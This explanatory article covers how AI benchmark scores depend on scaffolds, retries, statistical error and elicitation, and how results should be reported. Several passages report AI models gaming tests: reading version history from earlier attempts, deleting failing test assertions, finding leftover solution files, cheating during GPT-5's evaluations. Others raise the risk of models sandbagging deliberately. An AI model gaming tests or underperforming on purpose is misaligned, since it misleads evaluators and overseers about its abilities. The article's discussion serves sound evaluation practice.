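# How AI benchmark results should be reported, and what test scaffolds mean for safety testing

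## What a benchmark score measures, and what a scaffold is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and testers use it to measure what an AI model can do. Some benchmarks resemble exams, such as GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Others are closer to jobs, such as SWE-bench Verified, in which the model has to write code that resolves 500 problem reports from open-source Python software. Developers publish scores in the model report (also known as a system card or model card) that accompanies a new model, and outside organisations rerun many of the same tests. Some companies and governments also apply extra safeguards or duties when a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a level of tested or judged ability.

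A benchmark score of 70% reflects both the model and the test conditions, which include the wording of the instructions, the software that supplies the tools, how much work the tester let the model do, the number of tries and the program that marked the answers. Consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept open for comment until March 2026. What should a developer disclose about the test conditions when it publishes a score, and what may a regulator conclude from the number?

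### From task to score

SWE-bench Verified is a good example because many experiments use it. Each task comes from an issue that was reported and fixed in one of 12 Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix.

The tester writes a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, and chooses the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next piece of text. The tester also picks a scaffold (the software that lets the model act), the number of attempts, and a token budget. The token budget is the most text the model may read and write on a task before the test stops, counted in word fragments called tokens. When the model finishes, a grader marks the result. On SWE-bench Verified,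 the grader is a set of test programs that the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, and others check that the repair broke nothing else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and the score is the average over all tasks.

Besides a single average, testers can report a capability curve, which plots the score against the compute they allowed. They can also estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Task length means the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

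### One task through a scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The scaffold gives it tools, manages its context (the text it has as input at any moment) and runs it in a loop. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. Many sources call the scaffold a "harness", which causes some confusion because the word also refers to the software that runs a whole benchmark and adds up the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore distinguishes the "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness".

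Scaffolds can be very small. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes one whose core loop takes 100 lines of code and whose only tool is bash, the standard command line. Suppose it is given a SWE-bench task from SymPy, an algebra library. The task is to fix a function that solves xⁿ = a (mod p) but omits the solution x = 0 when p divides a.

The scaffold places the issue and its own instructions in the context and calls the model. The model replies with a command that searches the code for the function's name. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it and adds the output to the context. That output shows which file holds the function, so the model's next reply is a command to read the file. Later commands edit the file and run the example from the issue, which returns 0 among the solutions. Each pass through the loop adds one reply and one result to the context. The loop ends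 when the model replies that the job is finished, and then the grader runs.

A scaffold can help or harm a run at almost any point. If the model mistypes a command, a scaffold that returns the error message lets it try again, while one that stops there records a failure. Long outputs fill the context, and a scaffold that shortens them may remove a line the model needs. Anthropic found that summarising old context was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks, so its engineers had to clear the context and restart the model from a written handover.

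Testing software has choices of this kind built in, and they can change the score without changing the model. *Agent Protocol*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the standard agent in AISI's Inspect toolkit encourages a model to continue if it stops using its tools. AISI's *Agent Basics* tells testers always to set some limit on messages, tokens or time, so that a stuck run ends.

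### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose a model solves a given task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts (p = 0.2) has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

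The formula works for one task at a time, but it badly overestimates success when applied to a benchmark average, because tasks differ in difficulty and retries do little for the very hard ones. Bjarnason and colleagues ran an open coding model, DeepSWE-preview, ten times on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. From that average, the formula predicts 88% for five attempts, but the actual figure was 52.9%. *The Retry Tax* (2026) gives an example of two benchmarks that both average 50% on one attempt. One has half its tasks at p = 0.9 and half at p = 0.1, while the other has every task at p = 0.5. With two attempts, the score rises to 59% on the mixed benchmark and 75% on the uniform one.

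*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual remedy. The tester runs n attempts on each task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes c. The estimate for that task is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n recorded ones include at least one success. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

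The practical meaning of pass@k depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. One of Chen and colleagues' 2021 models solved 37.7% of problems with a single answer, and 77.5% if any of 100 answers counted. When they selected one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. An attacker trying to break into a computer learns at once which attempt worked, so pass@k is relevant there. Someone who wants reliable service cares more about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which was 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview at five attempts.

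Keeping repeated attempts independent takes some care. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, requires each of three attempts to start from a fresh environment with no memory of the others, allows a replacement attempt only after an infrastructure fault, and counts running out of budget as failure. With Inspect's option for multiple attempts, by contrast, a model that submits a wrong answer is told so and continues from there, so a score with three such attempts is not pass@3. Leftover files can also connect attempts. Anthropic caught Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

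### How much of a score is chance

A score has statistical error even with one attempt per task. If a model gets a proportion p̂ of n tasks right, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of p̂. A score of 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks.

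Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, and warns that the simple formula understates the error when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading test, the corrected error was three times larger. The formula is also unreliable on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that it gives a model with no correct answers an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 0 out of 20 runs from 0% to about 16%. This matters for safety tests, where a score of zero on a few dangerous tasks would be reassuring.

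Rerunning the same test shows how much its score varies by chance. Across the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tried, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness, did not eliminate the variation. If a new model beats the old one by two points on a single run, the difference may be due to chance.

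Noise of this size makes it hard to tell whether small differences in set-up matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four software libraries run GPQA-Diamond. The libraries use the same questions and answer options but differ in almost everything else.

| Library | Instruction to the model | System message (standing instructions) | Default temperature |
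|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0.0 |
| OpenAI simple-evals | Think step by step, end with the letter in a set format | Varies by model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | End with the letter in a set format | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, so the range does not establish a six-point effect of the settings. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a confidence interval of about six points either way, and Epoch AI saw similar swings when it repeated a single implementation. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range without any caveat.

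The company hosting the model had a much clearer effect. Scores for the open model GLM-4.6 on the same questions ranged from around 80% with some hosts to below 40% with others. Cut-off replies and refused requests caused part of this gap, since Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers after three retries. The scaffold also affects scores on agent benchmarks, by up to 15 points for one model on SWE-bench Verified.

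### The items on the test and the wider class of tasks

Testers often report a confidence interval without saying what quantity it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two such quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the whole population of similar questions from which those might have come.

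If a model solves the same 60 of 100 tasks every time, its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy still has an interval of about 50% to 70%, because it might do better or worse on another 100 tasks of the same kind. The simple formula therefore suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report* notes that, in tests of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider class. A result can thus show that model A beats model B on a benchmark without showing that A is better at that sort of problem.

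Repeating the test reduces only part of the uncertainty. In Miller's example, questions are spread evenly from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Even unlimited repeats then remove at most two thirds of the variance, and only more questions reduce the rest. Keller and colleagues prefer a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, which gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

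I'd be wary of how far "similar questions" stretches, though.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public Python projects and are not a random sample of all programming work. So an interval for generalized accuracy applies to other tasks of that kind, but not to, for example, a bank's private code.

### What the interval leaves out

Apart from chance error, a test can also measure the wrong thing, as the SymPy task above does. The original repair dealt with three issues and the hidden tests check all three, but the task description mentions only one. OpenAI found that models often made the requested repair but still failed. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably, and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

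Other faults push scores up. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, which means its training data included them. The Decoder describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger models on SWE-bench because the test environment still contained later versions of the code, including the solutions.

A patch that passes the tests may also fall short of what people want. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches from 2024 and 2025 models. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic grader, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written patches that the projects had accepted.

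METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human programmer would, and better prompting might have resolved many of the complaints. These are examples of poor elicitation. Elicitation is the work done after training to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra compute or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would give. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, also leaves the score below the model's ability.

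Faults in a benchmark and a restrictive scaffold can together lower a model's score a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not break down how much of the increase came from the repairs and how much from the scaffold. A confidence interval around the original 42% would not have revealed either problem.

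## The case for reporting scores as lower bounds

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, far below what it could do. Because of cases like this, some evaluators treat any score as a lower bound on ability. On this view, a developer who measures 42% learns that the model can do at least that much, but learns little about how much more it can do.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

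Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that completes a task has shown it has the ability. A model that fails may lack the ability, but the tester may also have written a poor prompt, left out a tool or stopped the run too early. No principled method exists for telling whether a tester has brought out everything a model can do.

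Their main example involves buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. In the first published tests on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts, so the original 5% was far below what the model could do. These results are old now, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might depend less on their scaffolds.

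*Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), treats adequate elicitation as an assumption that developers must defend, and argues that regulators should require them to do so. How hard it is to defend depends on the threat. For misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers could, which may be possible if they can fine-tune it or use a version without safety training. If the concern is that a model might act on its own against its developer's wishes, testers have to get close to its true limit, and the model might be sandbagging.

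METR gave similar reasons in its March 2024 guidelines for elicitation. People may modify a model if it is stolen or openly released. Even if they can't, many users will try many prompts on a widely used model, and it is hard to put an upper bound on what the cleverest of them will achieve. METR also considered that a developer could deliberately adjust a model to fail the particular tasks on the test while keeping most of its underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to do.

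### The formal statement

Let S(m, e) be the expected score of model m under elicitation e, for a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that gives credit only for real successes. Here e stands for everything the tester chooses, including the prompt, the scaffold, the budget and any fine-tuning. Define the model's ability on the benchmark as the best expected score that any elicitation in some permitted set E would give:

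C(m) = max over e in E of S(m, e).

C(m) is the maximum of S(m, e) over all e in E, so S(m, e) ≤ C(m) whichever e the tester picked. The elicitation gap, C(m) − S(m, e), is therefore never negative. A large part of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on any theory of how the model works.

The bound is only useful if E is chosen sensibly. If E includes a scaffold with the answers written into it, C(m) is 100% for every model and the bound is trivially true. Unlimited fine-tuning causes a milder version of this problem, since it can teach a model things it could not do before. METR's guidelines therefore cover the abilities a model could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". What is plausible depends on who does the enhancing, because a lone amateur has far less skill and computing power than a state.

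The inequality is also about the expected score, and the observed score may be higher by luck. The claim should therefore use the lower end of a confidence interval. For 60 successes on 100 tasks, the one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 standard errors below the observed score, or about 52%. The tester can then defend "at least 52% on tasks of this kind", but not "at least 60%".

For a single task, one real success proves only that the chance of success is above zero. If a model succeeds once in ten independent attempts, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is about 0.5%. That may be enough to worry someone guarding against an attacker who can retry many times, but it is a poor basis for saying that the model can do the task in the ordinary sense of "can".

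### How METR words its time horizons

METR shares the premise of this argument but publishes its time horizons as estimates. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the time a human expert needs to complete it. The 50% horizon is the task time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

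METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, attributed the very high upper end to having too few long tasks to "confidently upper bound" the model. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described checks meant to give more confidence that it was "not dramatically underestimating" the model. That is a claim that the elicitation gap is not huge, which is different from claiming that the score is a lower bound. Many of the checks relied on assurances from OpenAI, for instance that METR had not missed any elicitation technique.

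A time horizon can be too high even when every success is real, which is a good reason not to call it a lower bound. Human completion times are uncertain, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives one rough calculation in which correcting for that noise would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. In January, METR (2026) put the measure's usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. The bottom of Opus 4.5's interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, is closer to a lower bound than the headline figure, but the interval comes from resampling the tasks and leaves out errors that resampling cannot detect.

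In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, but that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. We can be surer that a model finished such a task than that the task would take a person 40 hours, and a lower bound in hours depends on both.

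### How testers do serious elicitation

How useful a lower bound is depends on how hard the testers tried to raise it. Zero is a lower bound on any score, so a tester who makes no effort can still report a bound that is true but useless.

METR's guidelines call for at least a model fine-tuned to follow instructions and use tools, the best available scaffold, a command line and a way to handle tasks too long for the model's context. A tester with several versions of the model or scaffold should use the best-performing one, or at least one they have reason to expect will do best. The tester then runs the agent on a development set of tasks, reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds.

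| METR's term | Example | Treatment on the final test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure: easy to fix, with a fix that works on almost any task | The agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its token budget left | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real failure: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Let the failure stand, after a good-faith attempt to cure it on the development set |
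| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix may hurt on other tasks | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and let any later failures stand |

The tester keeps working on the development set until no spurious failures remain and every major type of failure has been dealt with, or the top five if new types keep appearing. Only after that does the tester run the agent on the test set. The tester records why each failed run failed, so that an outsider can check how the failures were sorted, and declares at the end that there is no known easy way to greatly improve performance.

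C(m) is ambiguous when different set-ups succeed on different tasks. Suppose a careful agent solves task A but runs out of tokens on task B, while a hasty agent solves only B. The best single set-up scores 50%, but a tester who may choose a set-up for each task gets 100%. An attacker with one target will choose whatever works on that target, while a company that wants one assistant for all its staff has to use a single set-up. A report has to state which of the two maxima its bound refers to.

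One of METR's options, counting a run as a success when it failed because of a fault in the agent code, does not give a strict lower bound. If the code cut off half the instructions, for example, the model never did the task, and it might have failed even with the full instructions. METR said openly that it wanted to measure what moderate effort could achieve without the evaluator having to make all of that effort. That goal is sensible for someone worried about missing a danger, but the result is a projection. To get a lower bound, the tester has to repair the fault and run the task again.

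Rerunning only failed tasks can inflate a score. If a model succeeds half the time, it will fail about 50 of 100 tasks. A tester who blames ten of those failures on glitches and reruns them will get about five more successes and report 55%. The remedy is to rerun every task the glitches affected, including those the model passed. METR's guidelines warn against using this kind of discretion to lower a score, since they assume a developer who wants to look safe, but a developer advertising a product is tempted to raise it.

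METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation that way. Its practice in 2026 looks broadly similar. Staff choose a scaffold using a small development set, remove spurious failures, and then run the model six independent times on each task in a larger, separate test set. They also check whether the model had enough tokens, because a score still rising when the budget runs out is a loose lower bound.

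*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote for its own research teams. Researchers set a baseline, decide what type of analysis they will do and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They look for egregious failures, try prompting techniques that might help, and guard against leaks between the data they tune on and the data they test on. They also report what didn't work, which AISI says is to save colleagues from repeating the effort. This record also shows how many things the team tried before arriving at its best score.

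The most detailed advice on dividing up the tasks is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from July 2026. The network brings together nine countries, including the UK and the US, and the European Union. It recommends three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves
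- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the tester does not look at until the tuning is over.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a larger share of a very large benchmark can go to the final test. Applied to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they would leave 100 to 150 for the reported score. The guide is mainly about question-and-answer tests, and other documents cover the problems specific to agents, though the network considers many of the guide's practices suitable for agents too. The guide describes tuning on the same items that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

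### What can push a score above the ability

The bound S(m, e) ≤ C(m) applies only when points come from real successes. If a model can earn points in some other way, its score may be higher than its ability, so the score can't be treated as a lower bound.

Leaked answers are the best-known problem. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked had been trained on some of SWE-bench Verified. In its guidelines, METR asks for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim passages from a known solution, or a high score from an agent whose reasoning on the task was poor. If memorisation raised the score significantly, the tester drops the task and reweights the rest. An unusually high score is not enough by itself, because it may be legitimate. About 15% of METR's time-horizon tasks are public, and METR has since found that removing them makes little difference to most models' 50%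 horizons but cuts that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. The cause was high scores on RE-Bench, one of the sources of METR's tasks, and those scores seem legitimate to METR.

A developer can also raise its model's score without any leaked answers. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range where METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A company that trained its model on similar problems could raise the model's horizon a good deal, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the evidence for rapid progress also includes six years of earlier results and similar trends on other data. That is a fair defence of the trend across models, but it does not establish a lower bound on any one model's ability.

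Cheating by the model is harder to spot from the score. The International Network's examples include searching online for the benchmark's answers, removing test assertions that fail and finding solution files left in the environment. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning during its 2025 tests detected many cases of cheating. The same review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR now flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before any scores are changed. A model that cheats shows that it can find flaws in test software, but not that it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

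To catch this, the tester needs a full record of each run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends tracking everything the agent received, did and produced. Even what the agent received can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves the model may each add instructions.

Grader errors can shift a score either way. Suppose a model really solves a share q of tasks, and the grader passes a share f of wrong solutions and rejects a share r of right ones. The expected score is then

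q(1 − r) + (1 − q)f,

which is greater than q whenever q < f/(f + r). With equal error rates, the grader flatters any model that solves fewer than half the tasks and is harsh on any model that solves more. If f and r are both 10%, a model that solves 10% of tasks scores 18%, and one that solves 90% scores 82%. The risk of overstatement is therefore greatest on the hardest tests, where true success is rare. On a test of dangerous skills, a model with no ability at all would score 10% with this grader.

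Lucky guesses have a similar effect. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score 70% on average. Guessing helps less when the model has to write working code, but METR still treats successes on very hard tasks as a red flag. It does the same for very uneven scores across runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.

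### Choosing the best of ten scaffolds

The advice to use the best-performing scaffold can itself inflate a score, even if the grader is perfect and nobody cheats. Suppose a tester tries ten scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 50%, and scores each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

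50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7,

or about 58%. By assumption, no scaffold in the set does better than 50%, so the supposed lower bound is nearly eight points too high. Taking the lower end of the winner's confidence interval is only a partial cure. Each scaffold has a 5% chance that its one-sided 95% limit lies above the truth, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

Testers usually run every scaffold on the same tasks, which tends to reduce the problem. If the sample happens to contain many easy tasks, all ten scores rise together, so the easy sample doesn't separate the top scaffold from the rest. Each scaffold's results on a given task still vary by chance, by an amount that depends on the tasks.

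| Ten scaffolds, each 50% on average | Chance spread between scaffolds | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of 100 tasks | 5 points | 58% |
| Same 100 tasks, each a coin toss for every scaffold | 5 points | 58% |
| Same 100 tasks, half with a 90% chance of success and half with 10% | 3 points | 55% |
| Same 100 tasks, with every scaffold always solving the same 50 | 0 points | 50% |

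Real benchmarks probably fall in between. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The same logic applies to comparisons between models, where METR judges that correlated performance makes the error bars only "a bit smaller". If the sample is too easy overall, testing scaffolds on the same tasks stops that error from influencing the choice of scaffold, but the error stays in the reported score.

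If one scaffold is truly much better than the others, it will nearly always win and its score will need little correction. The inflation is worst when a tester tries many near-equal variants on a small benchmark, as in much prompt tuning. With 100 equal variants and separate samples, the expected best score rises to about 63%.

Scoring the winner on fresh tasks removes the bias, because its expected score there is 50% whichever scaffold won. This is the purpose of the International Network's evaluation set. The final score is less precise, though, because it comes from fewer tasks. A benchmark of 100 tasks leaves 20 to 30 for the final test, and with 25 tasks the 95% interval around 50% runs from about 30% to 70%. A tester who can't set tasks aside can instead use a higher confidence level for each scaffold's lower bound. With ten scaffolds, using 99.5% lower bounds keeps the overall chance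 of overstating one to about 5%. A best score of 58% on 100 tasks then supports a claim of "at least 45%".

### When a report may say "lower bound"

A report that has justified calling its score a lower bound might state the result like this: "In scaffold X, with Y tokens per task and one attempt each, the model solved 60 of 100 tasks that were not used in tuning. Its success rate on tasks of this kind is at least 52%, with 95% confidence, and better elicitation may raise it." Reporting only that the model scored 60% and that this is a lower bound omits the set-up, the allowance for chance and the kind of tasks tested.

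Before calling a score a lower bound, the tester should read the successful runs. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks for a written account of every run that fell short of the best possible score, which is a good way to find ability the test missed. But a lower bound stays true if the test misses some ability, while a false success can push the score above the model's real ability, so the passing runs matter more here. If there are too many to read, the tester can check a random sample by hand to estimate how often the grader passes bad work, then lower the bound to match. The report should also give the score that guessing would earn, compare results on public and private tasks where both exist, and disclose how many set-ups the tester tried and which runs were repeated.

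These checks make the lower bound valid, but they don't bring it closer to the model's real ability. The most useful item for closing that gap is METR's declaration that the testers know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggests testing the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the score.

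## The case for fixed and comparable test conditions

Lower bounds can't rank two models. If one model can do at least 52% of a set of tasks and another can do at least 45%, the second may still be better, because nobody knows how far each is above its bound. People who want a ranking therefore ask testers to run every model under the same conditions. Others care more about products than models, and want to test each model with the scaffold its customers get.

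### Why different scaffolds spoil a ranking

Suppose one developer reports 62% for model A in scaffold Y, and another reports 54% for model B in scaffold X. Model A looks eight points better. Then someone runs the two missing combinations and gets these (invented) results:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 62% | 56% |
| Model B | 54% | 58% | 56% |
| Average | 52% | 60% | 56% |

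The models score equally on average, and the eight-point lead came entirely from the better scaffold. B scores four points higher than A when both use scaffold X, and A scores four points higher when both use scaffold Y.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this in general terms. Let S(m, h) be the score of model m in scaffold h. Over a grid of models and scaffolds,

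variance of S(m, h) = model variance + scaffold variance + interaction variance.

For the table above, the three terms are 0, 16 and 4 squared percentage points. The interaction term is above zero because each model does relatively better in a different scaffold, and a large interaction can reverse a ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the last two terms often outweigh the first when models of similar ability work on long tasks, and in their tests, changing the scaffold changed scores more than changing the model. A ranking that mixes scaffolds may therefore mostly reflect the engineering around the models.

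### The locked-scaffold protocol

Under a locked-scaffold protocol, the tester chooses one scaffold, discloses its settings and runs every model in it. The tasks, the computing environment, the stopping rules and the scoring program also stay the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list existing examples, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, and a common scaffold for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Epoch AI suggests comparing models with mini-SWE-agent, a very small scaffold with only a command line, because it is concerned that customising the scaffold for each model turns into tuning for the test.

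Fixing the scaffold before seeing any results also stops a developer from trying ten scaffolds and publishing the luckiest score.

A locked protocol has to specify which resource it equalises, because models given the same limit on one resource can use different amounts of another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed every model 50 steps per task. In their simplest scaffold, Kimi K2.6 used 60.4 million tokens and GPT-5.4 used 18.9 million, but the Kimi runs cost $24 and the GPT runs cost $34. A tight cap on tokens would therefore have hurt Kimi more, while a tight cap on spending would have hurt GPT-5.4 more.

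A ranking from tests in a single scaffold applies only to that scaffold. For a wider claim, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a factorial protocol, in which testers run at least two models in at least two meaningfully different scaffolds and count how often the ranking reverses. They accept either protocol and don't want the whole field to adopt one scaffold, but they insist that testers disclose the scaffold they used, including its tools, its retry rules and how it shortens old context.

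### Hardt on rankings and test preparation

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He explains why in an essay, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test sets locked away. Instead, they put them on the internet and competed on them for years, and the field still made progress.

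Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another far better than scores do. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as the well-known image benchmark ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo cites a similar 2019 result from Recht and colleagues, who made a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

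Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models, because developers train them on different data and outsiders can't check what that data included. A weaker model may outrank a stronger one because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. Average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs without the training and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

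This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, at least for small models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, most of the tests were multiple choice, and none involved agents. The experiment also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

Zhang (2026), the experiment's first author, points out in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that the usual kind of ranking shows which model works best immediately, while the other kind shows which adapts best to new data. A company that will never fine-tune a model has more use for the usual kind.

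A locked scaffold does not correct for unequal preparation. If one developer has trained its model on the public scaffold's tools and another hasn't, the first has an advantage even though the test conditions are identical.

Hardt also warns that adding weak models to a ranking that combines many benchmarks can change the order at the top. Suppose model A beats B on two benchmarks and B beats A on a third, so A has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67). Two weak models then join, placing last on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third, where A falls to fourth. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads although neither model has changed.

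### When the common scaffold suits one model better

A locked scaffold can handicap a model whose developer built it for different tools or instructions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a result from LangChain, a company that makes agent software, in which a scaffold tuned for one model gave a lower score with another. The interface used to reach a model can also affect its score. Most testing software can send requests in a standard format that many companies support. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Testing every model through the standard interface would look fair but could lower the score of MiniMax's model by that much.

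Defenders of locking can correctly reply that the ranking holds for the scaffold used in the test, but that only helps people who plan to use a similar one. The factorial protocol gives defenders a stronger reply, because it shows whether the ranking stays the same when the scaffold changes. In the invented table the ranking changes, so neither model is better overall.

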